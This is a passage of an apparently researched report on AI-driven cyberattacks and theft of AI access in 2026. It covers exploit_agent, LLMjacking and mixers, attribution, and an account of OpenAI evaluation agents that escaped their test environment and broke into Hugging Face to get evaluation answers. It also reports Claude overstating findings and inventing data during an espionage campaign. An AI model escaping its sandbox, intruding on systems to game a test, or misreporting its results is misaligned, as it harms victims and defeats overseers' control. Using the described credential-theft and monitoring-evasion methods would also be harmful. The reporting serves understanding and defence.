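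The word "transition" may also be too strong. Microsoft still counts infostealers among the most pervasive threats in cybercrime, and Mitchell reports that some now also search for the configuration files of AI coding assistants, which can contain unprotected keys to paid AI services. One campaign is stronger evidence that criminals have added a second method than that they are abandoning infostealers.

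### Details that Google left out

EconoTimes notes that Google did not name the attacker or the organisation whose cloud was hijacked, give an exact number of stolen credentials, or say what happened to them. Some of the thousands of credentials may have been of little use because they were out of date or belonged to accounts that also ask for a code from the owner's phone. The harm the campaign did can't be determined without knowing whether anyone used or sold them.

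The accounts also don't identify the chatbot, so it is unclear whether its maker could have used its own records to detect six hours of scanning and theft. They leave out how the attacker first got in, which matters because a stolen key and an unpatched server would call for different precautions.

Another missing detail is why the campaign ended. The agents may have run out of targets, or the attacker may have had enough credentials. Someone may also have noticed and cut off the agents' access, in which case the six hours would reflect the defenders' speed more than the agents'.

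## Stolen and resold access to AI models

Attackers can download an agent framework for free, but they usually have to pay for the LLM that drives it. AI companies charge for frontier models by the token, and an agent uses far more tokens than a person chatting with a model.

Much of the cost comes from repetition. An LLM keeps no memory between requests, so the agent's software must resend the job's history at every step. If each of 100 steps adds 2,000 tokens of scan results and error messages, the job produces 200,000 tokens of new text, but the model processes about 10 million (2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 10.1 million). Summaries and databases like ARTEX's shared graph reduce the repetition, but planning one intrusion with ARTEX still took roughly 1.4 billion tokens, according to Trent.

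An attacker can get this much use by opening accounts under false identities, using someone else's account or cloud, or downloading a model and running it on their own hardware. exploit_agent's operator used both frontier and local models, but the press reports don't include the source of the keys for the frontier models.

### Accounts under false identities

A criminal who pays for an account under a false name gets reliable access, but the AI company can still read the requests and close the account. Opening many accounts reduces that risk and can cost nothing. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes resellers who use bots to register fake customers and collect the free credits that cloud companies offer.

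One reseller, Poison Claude, sold cheap access to Anthropic's models by collecting $100 credits from Amazon's cloud service. Its operators accidentally revealed that it had nearly 900 active users. Kirk's team at the identity company Okta logged more than 105,000 attempts in one month to sign up for free trials at a company that makes AI video. The attempts came from 251 internet addresses, an average of about 420 per address. Kirk doesn't report how many succeeded.

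In these schemes, the company that offers the credits bears the loss. When criminals use a real customer's account, the customer gets the bill.

### How a stolen key becomes a bill

Security companies call the theft of paid access to AI models **LLMjacking**, after cryptojacking, the secret use of other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

Suppose a programmer at a travel agency publishes code on GitHub and forgets that it contains the agency's API key. A criminal's scanning software finds the key and tests it with a tiny request, which costs almost nothing and sets off no alarm. The criminal sells the key to a reseller, whose customers are using it by that evening. The agency may not find out until the monthly bill arrives.

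*LLMjacking* (David, 2026) reports that one group collected companies' keys from public GitHub repositories and tested them without the victims' security tools detecting it. Palo Alto Networks investigated cases in which attackers connected exposed credentials to a resale service within minutes, which led to nearly $1 million in charges.

Criminals also steal keys from infected computers. Kirk's team analysed infostealer data released on Telegram in August, which came from 5,871 machines in 162 countries. It contained dozens of working API keys and thousands of valid session tokens, which let a thief use an account that is already signed in. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that a group called UNC6780 collects credentials for AI tools and sells them to other groups.

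A stolen cloud account can be as useful to a thief as a key for an AI model, because the thief can use the account to turn on AI services. David writes that attackers did this in several cases Mandiant investigated, where the victim had never turned on the AI service. A company that doesn't use AI can therefore still receive a large bill for it.

Small firms can suffer most. The accounting firm KPMG describes a three-person development team in Mexico that normally paid Google $180 a month. After someone stole its key, the team incurred more than $82,000 in charges in 48 hours, about 38 years' worth of its usual bills. According to KPMG, a default setting made this type of theft easier, because an old key that a company had published for a service like Google Maps could also access Gemini once the company enabled Gemini.

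### The GitHub token intrusion

In April 2026 an intruder used a leaked GitHub access token to get into an organisation's cloud. Such a token lets a program use someone's GitHub account without a password. Google described the case in its September tracker, but accounts of it leave out how the intruder got from GitHub to the cloud. Companies often store cloud credentials alongside their code, or let GitHub install new versions of their software in the cloud automatically, and either could have given the intruder a way in.

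Mitchell reports that the intruder then switched on AI services for businesses, installed tools for accessing AI models and started rented computers. The intruder also asked for a larger quota of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models. Cloud companies limit how many each customer can use, partly because they are scarce and expensive.

The intruder already had some of these processors, since SiliconANGLE writes that the token let them start machines with high-performance graphics processors at the victim's expense. It is not known whether the cloud company granted the request for more.

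The intruder could use the AI services to run a company's models while the victim paid for the tokens, and could use the processors to run a downloaded model. Lojo adds that the intruder installed agent frameworks, so they probably wanted to run agents and not just sell access. The purpose of the agents and the amount the victim had to pay are not publicly known.

### LLM mixers and the $100,000 bills

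*Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* (Udinmwen, 2026) covers the exploit_agent report and also mentions stolen AI access, including "$100,000 daily bills" and stolen tokens that criminals resell on "LLM Mixers". The figure and the term had appeared in Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on 2 November, two weeks before the exploit_agent report.

Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, quotes Google as having seen charges "exceeding $100,000 in a single day" in individual incidents, with totals at some organisations reaching $1 million. So $100,000 was not the maximum, and Google did not say that any victim lost that much day after day. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* claims that costs can reach six digits "in six minutes", but the passages it quotes from Google don't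 support this, and Muncaster quotes Google as writing "in a matter of hours".

*Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking* (Duggan, 2026) points out that Google gave no number of victims or total loss, so these are large cases it selected, not averages. The bills Google saw were similar to an estimate the security company Sysdig had made two years earlier. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) put the potential cost to a victim at more than $100,000 a day.

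An **LLM mixer** is a gateway between paying customers and a pool of stolen accounts. A customer sends a request to the mixer, which forwards it with one of the stolen keys and returns the model's answer. The mixer also records how much each customer uses. Google found that the criminals who break in and those who run the mixers are often different groups.

Google's main example is Jet Night, which advertised unlimited use of frontier models for about $60 a month. Duggan puts the typical price of a legitimate equivalent at $100 to $250, which makes the discount 40% to 76%. Kirk found discounts of 70% to 90% at other resellers, and Techzine reports 40% to 60% for a campaign last winter that Pillar Security uncovered. In that campaign, one party scanned the internet for poorly protected AI systems, another checked that they worked and a third sold access to them.

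Jet Night's victim faced nearly $1 million in charges. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) and *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* (Antipov, 2026) also report more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours. If those requests caused the whole bill, each would have cost almost $2, and the victim would have lost about ten times Google's headline daily figure in that time. The bill more likely built up over a longer period.

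The bills of nearly $1 million that Palo Alto Networks and Kirk mention may also belong to the same victim, since both say the charges built up until discovery and containment. Adding up the reported cases could therefore count some losses twice.

### What $100,000 buys

How much work $100,000 buys depends on the model. The table uses hypothetical prices and Trent's figure of 1.4 billion tokens for planning one ARTEX intrusion.

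| Price per million input tokens | Tokens for $100,000 | Intrusions planned |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 1 trillion | About 714 |
| $1 | 100 billion | About 71 |
| $5 | 20 billion | About 14 |

These numbers are rough. AI companies charge more for a model's output than for its input, which would lower the totals, but many discount text that an agent sends repeatedly, which would raise them. Even at $5, one day's theft would pay for planning attacks on more than a dozen organisations.

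At the same price of $5 per million tokens, Jet Night's $60 fee would buy 12 million tokens, only slightly more than the 100-step job described above uses. If the reseller paid list price, a customer who ran that job twice in a month would cost it more than the fee, and planning one ARTEX intrusion would cost it $7,000. A legitimate subscription can also include more use than the fee would buy by the token, but AI companies usually cap it. A reseller that offers unlimited use for $60 has to get its tokens for much less than list price, steal them, or quietly limit its customers.

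The reseller also earns far less than the victim loses. Jet Night would need about 1,667 subscribers to take in $100,000 a month, the amount some victims lost in a day. This hardly matters to the reseller, because it doesn't pay for the tokens.

Mitchell reports that the average underground price of AI accounts more than doubled in 2026. Possible reasons include rising demand, a smaller supply of stolen accounts, and access to better models through those accounts.

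### Why pooled access is hard to trace

Suppose an attacker sends 1,000 requests through a mixer that spreads them evenly over 50 stolen accounts. Each account receives 20 of them, mixed in with requests from students, programmers and other customers. An AI company that checks one account sees a small part of the attack and the name of a business that had nothing to do with it. If the accounts belong to several AI companies, none of them can see the whole attack.

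Closing a stolen account doesn't identify the attacker either. The mixer switches to another key, and the victim may lose a service that its staff need. Some thieves also change accounts within a victim's cloud. Sugue describes one who kept creating and deleting accounts to avoid limits, while watching the victim's billing page to track the cost of the theft.

Much of the trade has nothing to do with hacking. Palo Alto Networks says that many customers of such services are developers looking for cheap access, and Kirk thinks it highly probable that people in China use the services to reach American models they can't use directly. Traffic from these customers makes an attacker's requests harder to spot. It also makes the size of the market a poor measure of how many AI-driven attacks the market supports.

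A mixer's customers aren't anonymous to its operator, who can read their requests as they pass through. Palo Alto Networks warns that some operators may search these requests for sensitive data. If the police seized a mixer's records, they might be able to link customers to particular attacks. A spy would probably avoid such a service.

### What AI and cloud companies do

Google disables accounts that it links to attacks and uses what it learns to train its models and filters so that they refuse similar requests. This works best when the account belongs to the attacker. If the account is stolen, the provider first has to distinguish the thief's requests from the customer's.

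Much of the published advice is for customers. Google recommends that they set spending caps, limit what each key can do and treat the unauthorised activation of an AI service as a serious security incident. Kirk suggests accepting a key only from known internet addresses, which would make a stolen key useless to a mixer elsewhere. Palo Alto Networks recommends sending all requests through a company's own gateway, which can monitor them. Gateways need protection too, since Google found attackers exploiting a vulnerability in LiteLLM, a popular gateway program, to gain administrator privileges.

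A spending cap can limit the loss even if every other precaution fails, but only if it blocks further requests instead of just sending an alert. If the Mexican team's account had stopped working at ten times its normal monthly bill, the theft would have cost at most $1,800.

AI providers could set such caps by default. Palo Alto Networks says many providers don't limit use, to avoid interrupting customers whose needs are hard to predict. A cap could, for example, shut off a shop's chatbot on its busiest day. But a provider that leaves accounts unlimited passes most of the risk to its customers, and Palo Alto Networks says they have "very little recourse" to recover the money.

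### Open-weight models as an alternative

None of these measures stops an attacker who runs an **open-weight model**. The developer of such a model has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone can download and run it. No AI company sees the attacker's requests, and the attacker can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful ones.

The main obstacle to running the most capable open-weight models is that they need several expensive graphics processors, but attackers can steal access to those too. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google suspects UNC6508, a China-linked espionage group, of running AI models in clouds it had broken into. According to SiliconANGLE, these were open-weight models, and using them kept the group's requests away from AI companies' monitoring.

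How much attackers lose by using an open-weight model depends on the task. A model from DeepSeek, which publishes the weights of its main models, was good enough for the mass attack on PaperCut servers, where the attacker already had a patch and public analysis to work from. Cutting off attackers' access to American frontier models would probably not help much against attacks like that.

But criminals still seem to want frontier models. In February, Google described Xanthorox, a criminal service that claimed to have its own AI model but relied on commercial ones. The rising price of stolen accounts also suggests that buyers see an advantage in them, although for some the advantage may only be not having to run their own hardware.

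The advantage is likely to be greatest for difficult work, such as turning the PHP flaws into a reliable exploit. Restricting access to the best models could delay attackers on such work until an open-weight model can do it. Even a few months' delay would give software makers time to use the better models to find and repair flaws first.

Cloud companies can also make open-weight models harder for attackers to use by checking requests for more graphics processors. In the GitHub token intrusion, the cloud company might have exposed the intruder by phoning the customer before granting the larger quota. Such checks would not stop an attacker who owned the hardware.

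## Who was behind the attacks

Google thinks a Russian speaker built or ran exploit_agent, but it has not named a person, a group or a government. Otto reports that Google bases this view on Russian-language comments in the code, which are notes programmers write to explain how it works.

Information Age adds that Google found the comments in one installation of exploit_agent on one server, and that a Russian speaker "may" have developed the framework, operated it or both. The developer and the operator could be different people. ARTEX passed from its developer to strangers within weeks, and if exploit_agent spread similarly, the comments could come from someone who never attacked a French website.

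### How attribution works

Investigators usually start with small traces, such as the language in the files, the attacker's working hours, and the servers' addresses. One trace proves little, but matching traces can link separate break-ins. If the same server and unusual script appear in break-ins at a newspaper and a ministry, one attacker was probably behind both, even if nobody knows who it is.

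Google gives each uncategorised cluster of activity a number with the prefix UNC. The hackers behind one cluster, UNC6293, tricked people into handing over passwords that gave access to their accounts. Google's *Distinct Clusters Target Individuals of Interest to Russia* (2026) describes this cluster and similar ones as Russian.

A label like "Russia-nexus" links attackers to a country without specifying its government's role. *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (Larsen, 2026), a GTIG member's summary of the team's May findings, refers to "suspected Russia-nexus threat actors", so even the link to Russia is tentative. Google made a stronger claim about APT28, the group that used PROMPTSTEAL, calling it "Russian government-backed".

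Governments can go further than companies in identifying attackers because they have intelligence that companies lack. On 8 October 2026, ten agencies from seven countries, including the FBI, CISA, NSA and NCSC-UK, published *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools*. The advisory links a series of data thefts to the Chinese government and names Integrity Technology Group as a company that enabled them.

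exploit_agent is at the bottom of this ladder. The public evidence consists of a language and some victims' data from one server, and the press accounts mention no UNC number and no match with an earlier break-in.

The API keys could help investigators identify the operator. An AI company can look up the account behind a key, how its owner paid and where the requests came from. If the operator used stolen keys, those records would lead to another victim first. The press accounts don't report whether anyone has checked them.

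The attacker in the August PaperCut campaign also used AI to compare software before and after a patch, and GreyNoise thinks that attacker probably speaks Russian too. Information Age covers both cases without linking them. A shared language and technique are not enough to attribute both to the same attacker.

### How far to trust the Russian comments

Russian is an official language in Belarus and Kyrgyzstan, and millions of people speak it in Kazakhstan, Ukraine, Israel and Germany. Even a comment by a native speaker doesn't show whether the writer was in Russia or whether a government was involved.

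The author may also have copied the comments, since programmers reuse each other's code, often with the original notes still in it. Copying is less likely for the instruction about API keys, because it mentions "auto-exploitation", which fits exploit_agent's purpose.

Alternatively, someone may have planted the clues. In February 2017 the defence company BAE Systems examined malware connected with attacks on banks in Poland and elsewhere. Its commands were Russian words in Latin letters, which suggested Russian speakers, but some were wrong in ways a native speaker would have noticed, as if from an online translator. BAE Systems concluded that the Lazarus group, which the US government attributes to North Korea, probably wrote the malware.

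Mistakes in the Russian exposed that disguise. Today an LLM could write fluent comments for an attacker who doesn't know the language, so error-free comments are no longer good evidence that the author is a native speaker.

A false flag still seems unlikely. The Lazarus group put its Russian words in malware that it sent to victims, who were likely to examine it. The comments in exploit_agent were on the operator's own server, and researchers saw them only because the operator had left the server exposed. The operator could have staged the exposure too, but would have given up working attack software and stolen data to do it.

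### What the comment about the chat suggests

The instruction was to enter the keys in the configuration file rather than in the chat. Nobody has published how it came to be written, so any explanation is inference.

People who write a program only for themselves seldom include such instructions, so the author may have been preparing exploit_agent for other users, perhaps to sell or share it. It is also possible that an AI assistant wrote the file, including the reminder, and that the author left the reminder in, as the criminals in the May case did with a model's comments.

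If an assistant did write the file, the Russian comments still suggest that someone gave it instructions in Russian, because assistants usually reply in the language of the request. But the spelling and wording would be the model's, so investigators could not use them to link that person to other code.

### The French targets

If the operator deliberately chose French media, entertainment and education sites, the choice might reveal a motive.

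Media companies can be targets for governments. In 2015 hackers took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air, and France later attributed the attack to APT28, a group linked to the Russian state. A Russian state operation is therefore conceivable here, but entertainment and education sites are less obvious targets for one.

All three kinds of site are useful to criminals, who can redirect visitors to scams, steal customers' passwords or sell access to the site. The script that deleted rivals' webshells also fits someone who competes for hacked websites, although a spy would want to keep other hackers off a server too.

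The computer scientist Craig Costello told Information Age that states keep an "edge" in long, sophisticated operations against chosen targets, while AI makes it easier for smaller criminal groups to do work that used to require a specialist. The operator of exploit_agent attacked popular web applications and left the server open to anyone, which looks more like a small criminal group than a careful intelligence service. Intelligence services also make mistakes, so this only modestly favours the criminal explanation.

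### The China-nexus group

Google's November report also describes a group with links to China, which the press accounts don't connect with exploit_agent. Otto writes that this group was building an automated attack framework "for likely espionage work", but doesn't report that the group had used it against anyone. The group's links to China don't establish that the Chinese government directed the work.

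Google had described similar projects in September. According to SecurityBrief US, one China-linked espionage group tried to use Gemini to design a penetration-testing framework that would observe a target's systems, reason about what to do and carry out tasks such as finding which services a machine offers. Another China-linked group was experimenting with AI development tools to build a pipeline for breaking into systems and for the work that follows. The group asked several models to write exploits, write deceptive emails for particular recipients and fix errors.

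The second project aimed to automate attacks further than exploit_agent, whose reported automation ends with the exploit. The group in the November report may be behind one of these two projects, or it may be a third group.

Otto does not name a country for the attackers who used CAIRN and PentAGI, and gives only the locations of their targets, the United States and Asia. He mentions the China-nexus group directly after these attackers, so a reader could easily assume that China was behind their attacks as well.

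### How "Russian-speaking" became "Russian"

Otto's headline uses "Russian-speaking hackers" rather than "Russian hackers". Headlines in Russia and Ukraine also describe the hackers as Russian-speaking, including those of *Politico* (2026), a summary of Politico's reporting in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, and *Російськомовні хакери здійснили першу повністю автоматизовану ШІ-кібератаку*, from the Ukrainian site Texty.

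Other outlets were less careful. The headline of *Primul atac cibernetic realizat complet automatizat cu ajutorul AI, raportat de Google* (2026), from the Moldovan outlet PRO TV Chișinău, adds that suspicions point towards Russia, although the article begins with "Russian-speaking hackers". The Lithuanian site 15min filed *Prancūzija tapo dirbtinio intelekto pagrindu vykdomos programišių atakos taikiniu* under the keyword "Russian sabotage", although the headline accurately refers to Russian-language code.

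*Google says Russian AI bots carried out first fully automatic cyberattack* (Stevenson, 2026) went furthest in attributing the attack to Russia. The article, published in the American outlet Human Events with a picture of Vladimir Putin, says that Google "identified the hackers", but Google identified only their probable language. The phrase "Russian AI bots" is also misleading about the software, since nobody has published which companies made the models that exploit_agent used.

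This mistake is easy to make in English because "Russian" can refer to a language, a nationality or a state. The Russian language has separate words for "Russian-speaking" (*russkoyazychny*) and "belonging to the Russian state" (*rossiysky*), so a Moscow editor has to choose one.

### The outages in the United States

Google published its report during a run of serious technical failures in the United States. The Straits Times' *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated* (2026) lists disruptions on every weekday from Thursday 12 to Tuesday 17 November. They included a nationwide halt to departing flights, a Microsoft outage that affected email, problems at the bank JPMorgan Chase and a network disruption at the National Security Agency (NSA).

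Stevenson mentioned the outages in the line below his headline. Just The News' *Google warns ‘the era of autonomous attacks has arrived’ amid security concerns* also mentions a string of outages in its web address, but not in its headline.

Gil Messing, chief of staff at the Israeli security company Check Point, said in a radio interview on 17 November that attackers might be behind at least some of the failures, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US tech outages may signal new era of cyberwarfare, Israeli executive warns*. He named Russia, North Korea, Iran and perhaps China as the obvious suspects and predicted that evidence of malicious intent would emerge. The newspaper calls his assessment speculative and notes that he presented no evidence against any of the four countries.

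Messing was right that finding a malfunction doesn't explain what caused it. But he also argued that no sequence of technical failures had ever done so much damage, and the scale of damage is weak evidence of an attack. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers without any attacker.

He also thought it telling that US officials were careful not to rule out a cyberattack. The next day Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told a House committee that the failures were "not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack". He said they were separate outages caused by maintenance and technical changes. Officials traced the halt in air travel to the installation of a router in Arkansas.

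Clayton's wording might not rule out an independent hacker. The FBI's deputy director, Christopher Raia, largely addressed that possibility when he told the same hearing that there was "no indication whatsoever" of malicious activity in any of the incidents. In *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*, Matishak (2026) reports that the FBI was still checking and that officials had undermined their own reassurances by offering different explanations. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin had earlier said on television that AI might be responsible, but told the committee he was "98 percent confident" that no adversary was.

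Some organisations suffered attacks in November 2026. International Business Times UK's *Cyberattacks and Outages in November* (2026) found a mix of cyber incidents, software bugs and maintenance failures in the United States, with no sign of a common campaign.

The link to Europe comes mainly from a later article in The Jerusalem Post. Messing had said that the problem was "not just in the United States". On 19 November, the newspaper added his warning to its report on exploit_agent and wrote of outages "across the United States and Europe", but gave no European example. Paganini (2026), in *Poland takes its national e-government platform offline after a cyberattack*, reported on 12 November that Poland had taken its online platform for government services offline after a cyberattack, but neither article about Messing mentions that case.

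No public evidence connects any of these outages with exploit_agent. The system attacked web applications, its known targets were French websites, and it was not built to exploit a newly installed router.

The outages may be indirectly connected to AI. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Security officials tell Congress tech outages are not malicious* that officials blamed routine maintenance and patching, and that Clayton told the committee the rate of patching was increasing. He attributed the NSA's outage to maintenance related to PHP, whose developers had released an urgent security patch four weeks earlier. Organisations that rush to patch flaws before attackers can exploit them have less time to test the patches, so AI-driven attacks could cause outages even at organisations that were not attacked. The officials did not show that this happened in November.

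## Whether this was the first autonomous AI attack

Google claims only that it had never before seen an attacker leave all the work to AI, from finding a flaw to using it, which is a narrower claim than most of the headlines made. In July 2026, four months before Google's report, an OpenAI agent broke into the AI company Hugging Face with no person directing it. But nobody at OpenAI had wanted a break-in, whereas exploit_agent's operator ran a system made to attack.

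### What Google claimed

Kelli Vanderlee, who co-wrote the report, gave Information Age the most exact version of the claim. She called exploit_agent "the first example that we identified of a threat actor using LLMs" to automate finding the vulnerability, writing the exploit, and using it to get into organisations without permission.

The words "that we identified" allow for attacks that GTIG missed or that another company saw. "Threat actor" is the security industry's term for a person or group that attacks on purpose, so it excludes accidents. "LLMs" excludes older kinds of automation. A case counts only if the models did all three tasks.

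The sentence Otto quotes from the report is more ambiguous, because "for the first time" could mean the first time any attacker did this or the first time Google noticed one doing it. Otto mentions the Hugging Face breach at the bottom of the same article and sets it apart because it "did not appear aimed at specific targets". That distinction is weak because OpenAI's agent did single out Hugging Face. A better distinction is that no attacker was behind the Hugging Face breach.

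### Earlier reports, August 2025 to May 2026

In August 2025, Anthropic described an early case in which a criminal used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. Anthropic wrote in a report on a later case, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), that people had still directed the earlier operation. The criminal had started from hijacked VPNs, the connections staff use to reach an internal network from outside, so the AI did not have to find a way in.

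On 5 November 2025 Google listed five malicious programs with AI features, three of which it had seen in real operations. One was PROMPTSTEAL, the document-stealing program that APT28 used against Ukraine. It ran whatever commands an LLM sent back, without checking them. But APT28 had written the requests in advance, and the model turned each one into a line of code. The program also still had to reach a victim's computer disguised as an image generator. Google isn't the only source for this case, since CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's cyber response team, reported the same malware under another name.

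PROMPTFLUX, which used Gemini to rewrite its own code, was further from a real attack. Google found that it could not yet break into a device or network.

Anthropic published its second case eight days later. In mid-September 2025, it had detected a group using Claude Code to attack roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic linked the group to the Chinese state and confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. Claude explored the targets' systems, found vulnerabilities, wrote and tested exploits, tried stolen credentials on other machines, and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value.

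Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps: the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials, and the choice of which data to take.

These approvals took little time. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes on review. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes on review. If the shortest reviews went with the shortest tasks and the longest with the longest, the operator accounted for about 3% to 5% of the working time. That is less than the 10% to 20% Anthropic estimated for the whole campaign, probably because the larger figure includes choosing targets and getting started.

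An attack's success could still depend on a few minutes of review. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The 80% to 90% figure also leaves out the work of building the attack framework. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports that Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called this the hardest part and said that people did it. He thought the operation would have needed a team of about ten without AI, but he also said it was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". Anthropic itself claimed only that this was the first attack "largely executed without human intervention at scale".

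In May 2026 Google reported the zero-day exploit that criminals had probably developed with AI. Several well-known criminals had joined forces to use it in a mass attack. An AI model had helped with two of Vanderlee's three tasks, finding the flaw and writing the exploit, but Google didn't report how much guidance the model had needed. The criminals planned to carry out the attack themselves.

Google wrote that its discovery "may have prevented" the exploit's use. Help Net Security reports more definitely that the software's maker learned of the flaw before the planned campaign could start. Neither account names a victim.

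The same Google report describes a less noticed case that is more similar to exploit_agent. APT45, a North Korean group, sent an AI model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check that exploits for them worked. This resembles the research half of exploit_agent's work, but Google didn't report that any software then launched the exploits.

### The breach of Hugging Face

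Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. On 16 July 2026 it announced an intrusion into its production systems that was "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with the models and data its users see. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the intrusion as apparently one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack.

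Hugging Face didn't know who was responsible and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models had done it.

Models that OpenAI was evaluating internally, including one it had not released, escaped their test environment. OpenAI said the agent identified Hugging Face as a likely source of answers to the evaluation and broke in to get them, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

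The two companies' first accounts of the break-in did not match. OpenAI wrote that the agent had used stolen credentials and a zero-day. Hugging Face wrote that the agent had got in through a malicious dataset, which the company's systems then processed. The accounts may describe different parts of one intrusion. Hugging Face said the agent then gained more control of the machine, collected credentials and moved between groups of internal servers.

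Hugging Face logged more than 17,000 events during the attack and published a technical timeline of them on 28 July. Willison (2026) called the timeline "extremely detailed" in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. OpenAI published its own chronology in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. No other AI-run attack has detailed accounts from both the victim and the company that developed the models.

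Even so, the first accounts missed earlier activity by OpenAI's agents. In September, Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reported that the agents had hijacked Hugging Face users' accounts and searched the site for vulnerabilities as early as May, nearly two months before the main breach. This took about four months to become public, and an attacker trying to hide could keep a first attempt secret for much longer.

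The Hugging Face agent did several things that exploit_agent is not known to have done. It used a zero-day, while exploit_agent worked from patches. It continued its attack inside the victim's network. It also chose its own target, whereas people chose, or probably chose, the targets in the other cases. The victim also confirmed the break-in.

### What Google wrote in September

Google published its September tracker less than two months after the Hugging Face breach. Coverage of the November report often contrasts exploit_agent with a statement in that tracker, but journalists paraphrased the statement in two ways.

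SiliconANGLE reported in September that GTIG had seen no fully autonomous attack pipelines in use against real targets. Riley, who writes for the same outlet, repeated this in November and added that the situation had since changed. According to CyberInsider, Google's statement covered only pipelines that discover and exploit zero-days from end to end. SecurityBrief Asia also limited the statement to zero-days.

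On the broad version of its September statement, Google had explicitly said it had not seen anything like exploit_agent. Google could have repeated the narrow version in November, because nobody has reported that exploit_agent discovered a zero-day. The narrow version also leaves open whether GTIG had already seen attackers automate the exploitation of n-days.

The narrow version is probably closer to what Google wrote. Two outlets report it independently, while only one reports the broad version, and reporters more often drop a qualification than invent one. The tracker was long, though, and may have contained both statements. If Google made only the narrow statement, the September tracker is weak evidence that exploit_agent was new, and the claim depends on what GTIG wrote in November.

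SiliconANGLE reports that the September tracker covered activity from the second quarter, which ended in June, so GTIG may not have considered the July breach. It could also have excluded the breach because there was no threat actor. Gizmodo's article on the tracker, *Silicon Valley's AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off—for Cybercriminals*, similarly distinguishes AI agents that hack on their own from human hackers who use AI.

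### The cases compared

The table also includes the credential theft that took under six hours and the mass attack on PaperCut servers, because AI did much of the work in both.

| Case and date of report | What AI automated | What people did | Intent | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion campaign, August 2025 | Parts of the theft and extortion | Directed the operation | Money | Anthropic's account |
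| PROMPTSTEAL, November 2025 | Writing commands to collect documents | Wrote the requests and delivered the malware | Espionage | Google's analysis and a Ukrainian government report |
| Chinese espionage campaign, November 2025 | Most steps from reconnaissance to sorting stolen data | Chose targets and approved the main steps | Espionage | Anthropic's account |
| AI-assisted zero-day, May 2026 | Help with finding the flaw and writing the exploit | Planned the attack | Crime | Google's analysis of the exploit, no known victim |
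| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Choosing the target, breaking in and moving between servers | Set the evaluation | No intent to attack | Detailed accounts from the victim and OpenAI |
| Six-hour credential theft, September 2026 | Scanning for vulnerabilities and collecting credentials | Started the campaign and probably broke into the cloud | Probably money | Google's account of Mandiant's investigation |
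| PaperCut campaign, late 2026 | Comparing software versions, writing exploits and attacking servers | Started the project, later role unclear | Deliberate, motive unclear | GreyNoise's timeline and files from the attacker's project |
| exploit_agent, November 2026 | Everything from a new patch to the launch of an exploit | Set up the system and probably chose targets | Deliberate, motive unclear | Google's description of a server, no publicly documented automated break-in |

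The Chinese espionage campaign was broader than exploit_agent's reported work, because Claude also worked inside victims' networks. The campaign doesn't meet Vanderlee's definition, though, because a person had to approve the move to exploitation. Removing that approval step would have been easy to program, but the operators would then have been acting on Claude's mistakes.

A spy trying to get into one ministry can lose the chance if a bad exploit alerts the staff, but an attacker with thousands of possible victims can skip human review and find out which exploits fail by trying them. This may explain why the approval step disappeared first in attacks on ordinary websites.

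### Whether "first" holds up

The PaperCut campaign is the hardest case to rule out. The attacker's AI agents compared the patched and unpatched versions of the software, developed exploits and broke into hundreds of servers, which covers all three of Vanderlee's tasks. GTIG discussed the campaign in the same November report, so it evidently saw a difference. The difference may be that somebody decided to attack PaperCut and started the work four days after the first patch, while exploit_agent responded to new patches by itself. GTIG may also have thought that the PaperCut attacker intervened too often.

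The order of the two is also unknown, because Google hasn't published the date of exploit_agent's first attack. Vanderlee's wording makes the claim hard to disprove. If another company found a similar system from 2025, exploit_agent would still be the first that Google identified.

Other companies reported similar automation in 2026. Hunt.io and Diachenko described an AI agent running unattended in an operation against Thailand's finance ministry, and Cisco Talos wrote of "full automation of the attack chain" by penetration-testing frameworks. These reports make it less likely that exploit_agent was far ahead of other systems, though neither shows that a system found a flaw, wrote a new exploit for it and attacked with no person involved.

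Whether the Hugging Face breach was the first autonomous AI attack depends on whether an attack requires a human attacker. The distinction made no difference to Hugging Face's security team, who had to deal with the stolen credentials either way and called in law enforcement before anyone knew the cause. It does matter to a court and to anyone assessing what criminals can do. The breach showed what an AI agent could do in July, but the agent ran on an unreleased OpenAI model, so the breach didn't show that an attacker could get an agent to do the same.

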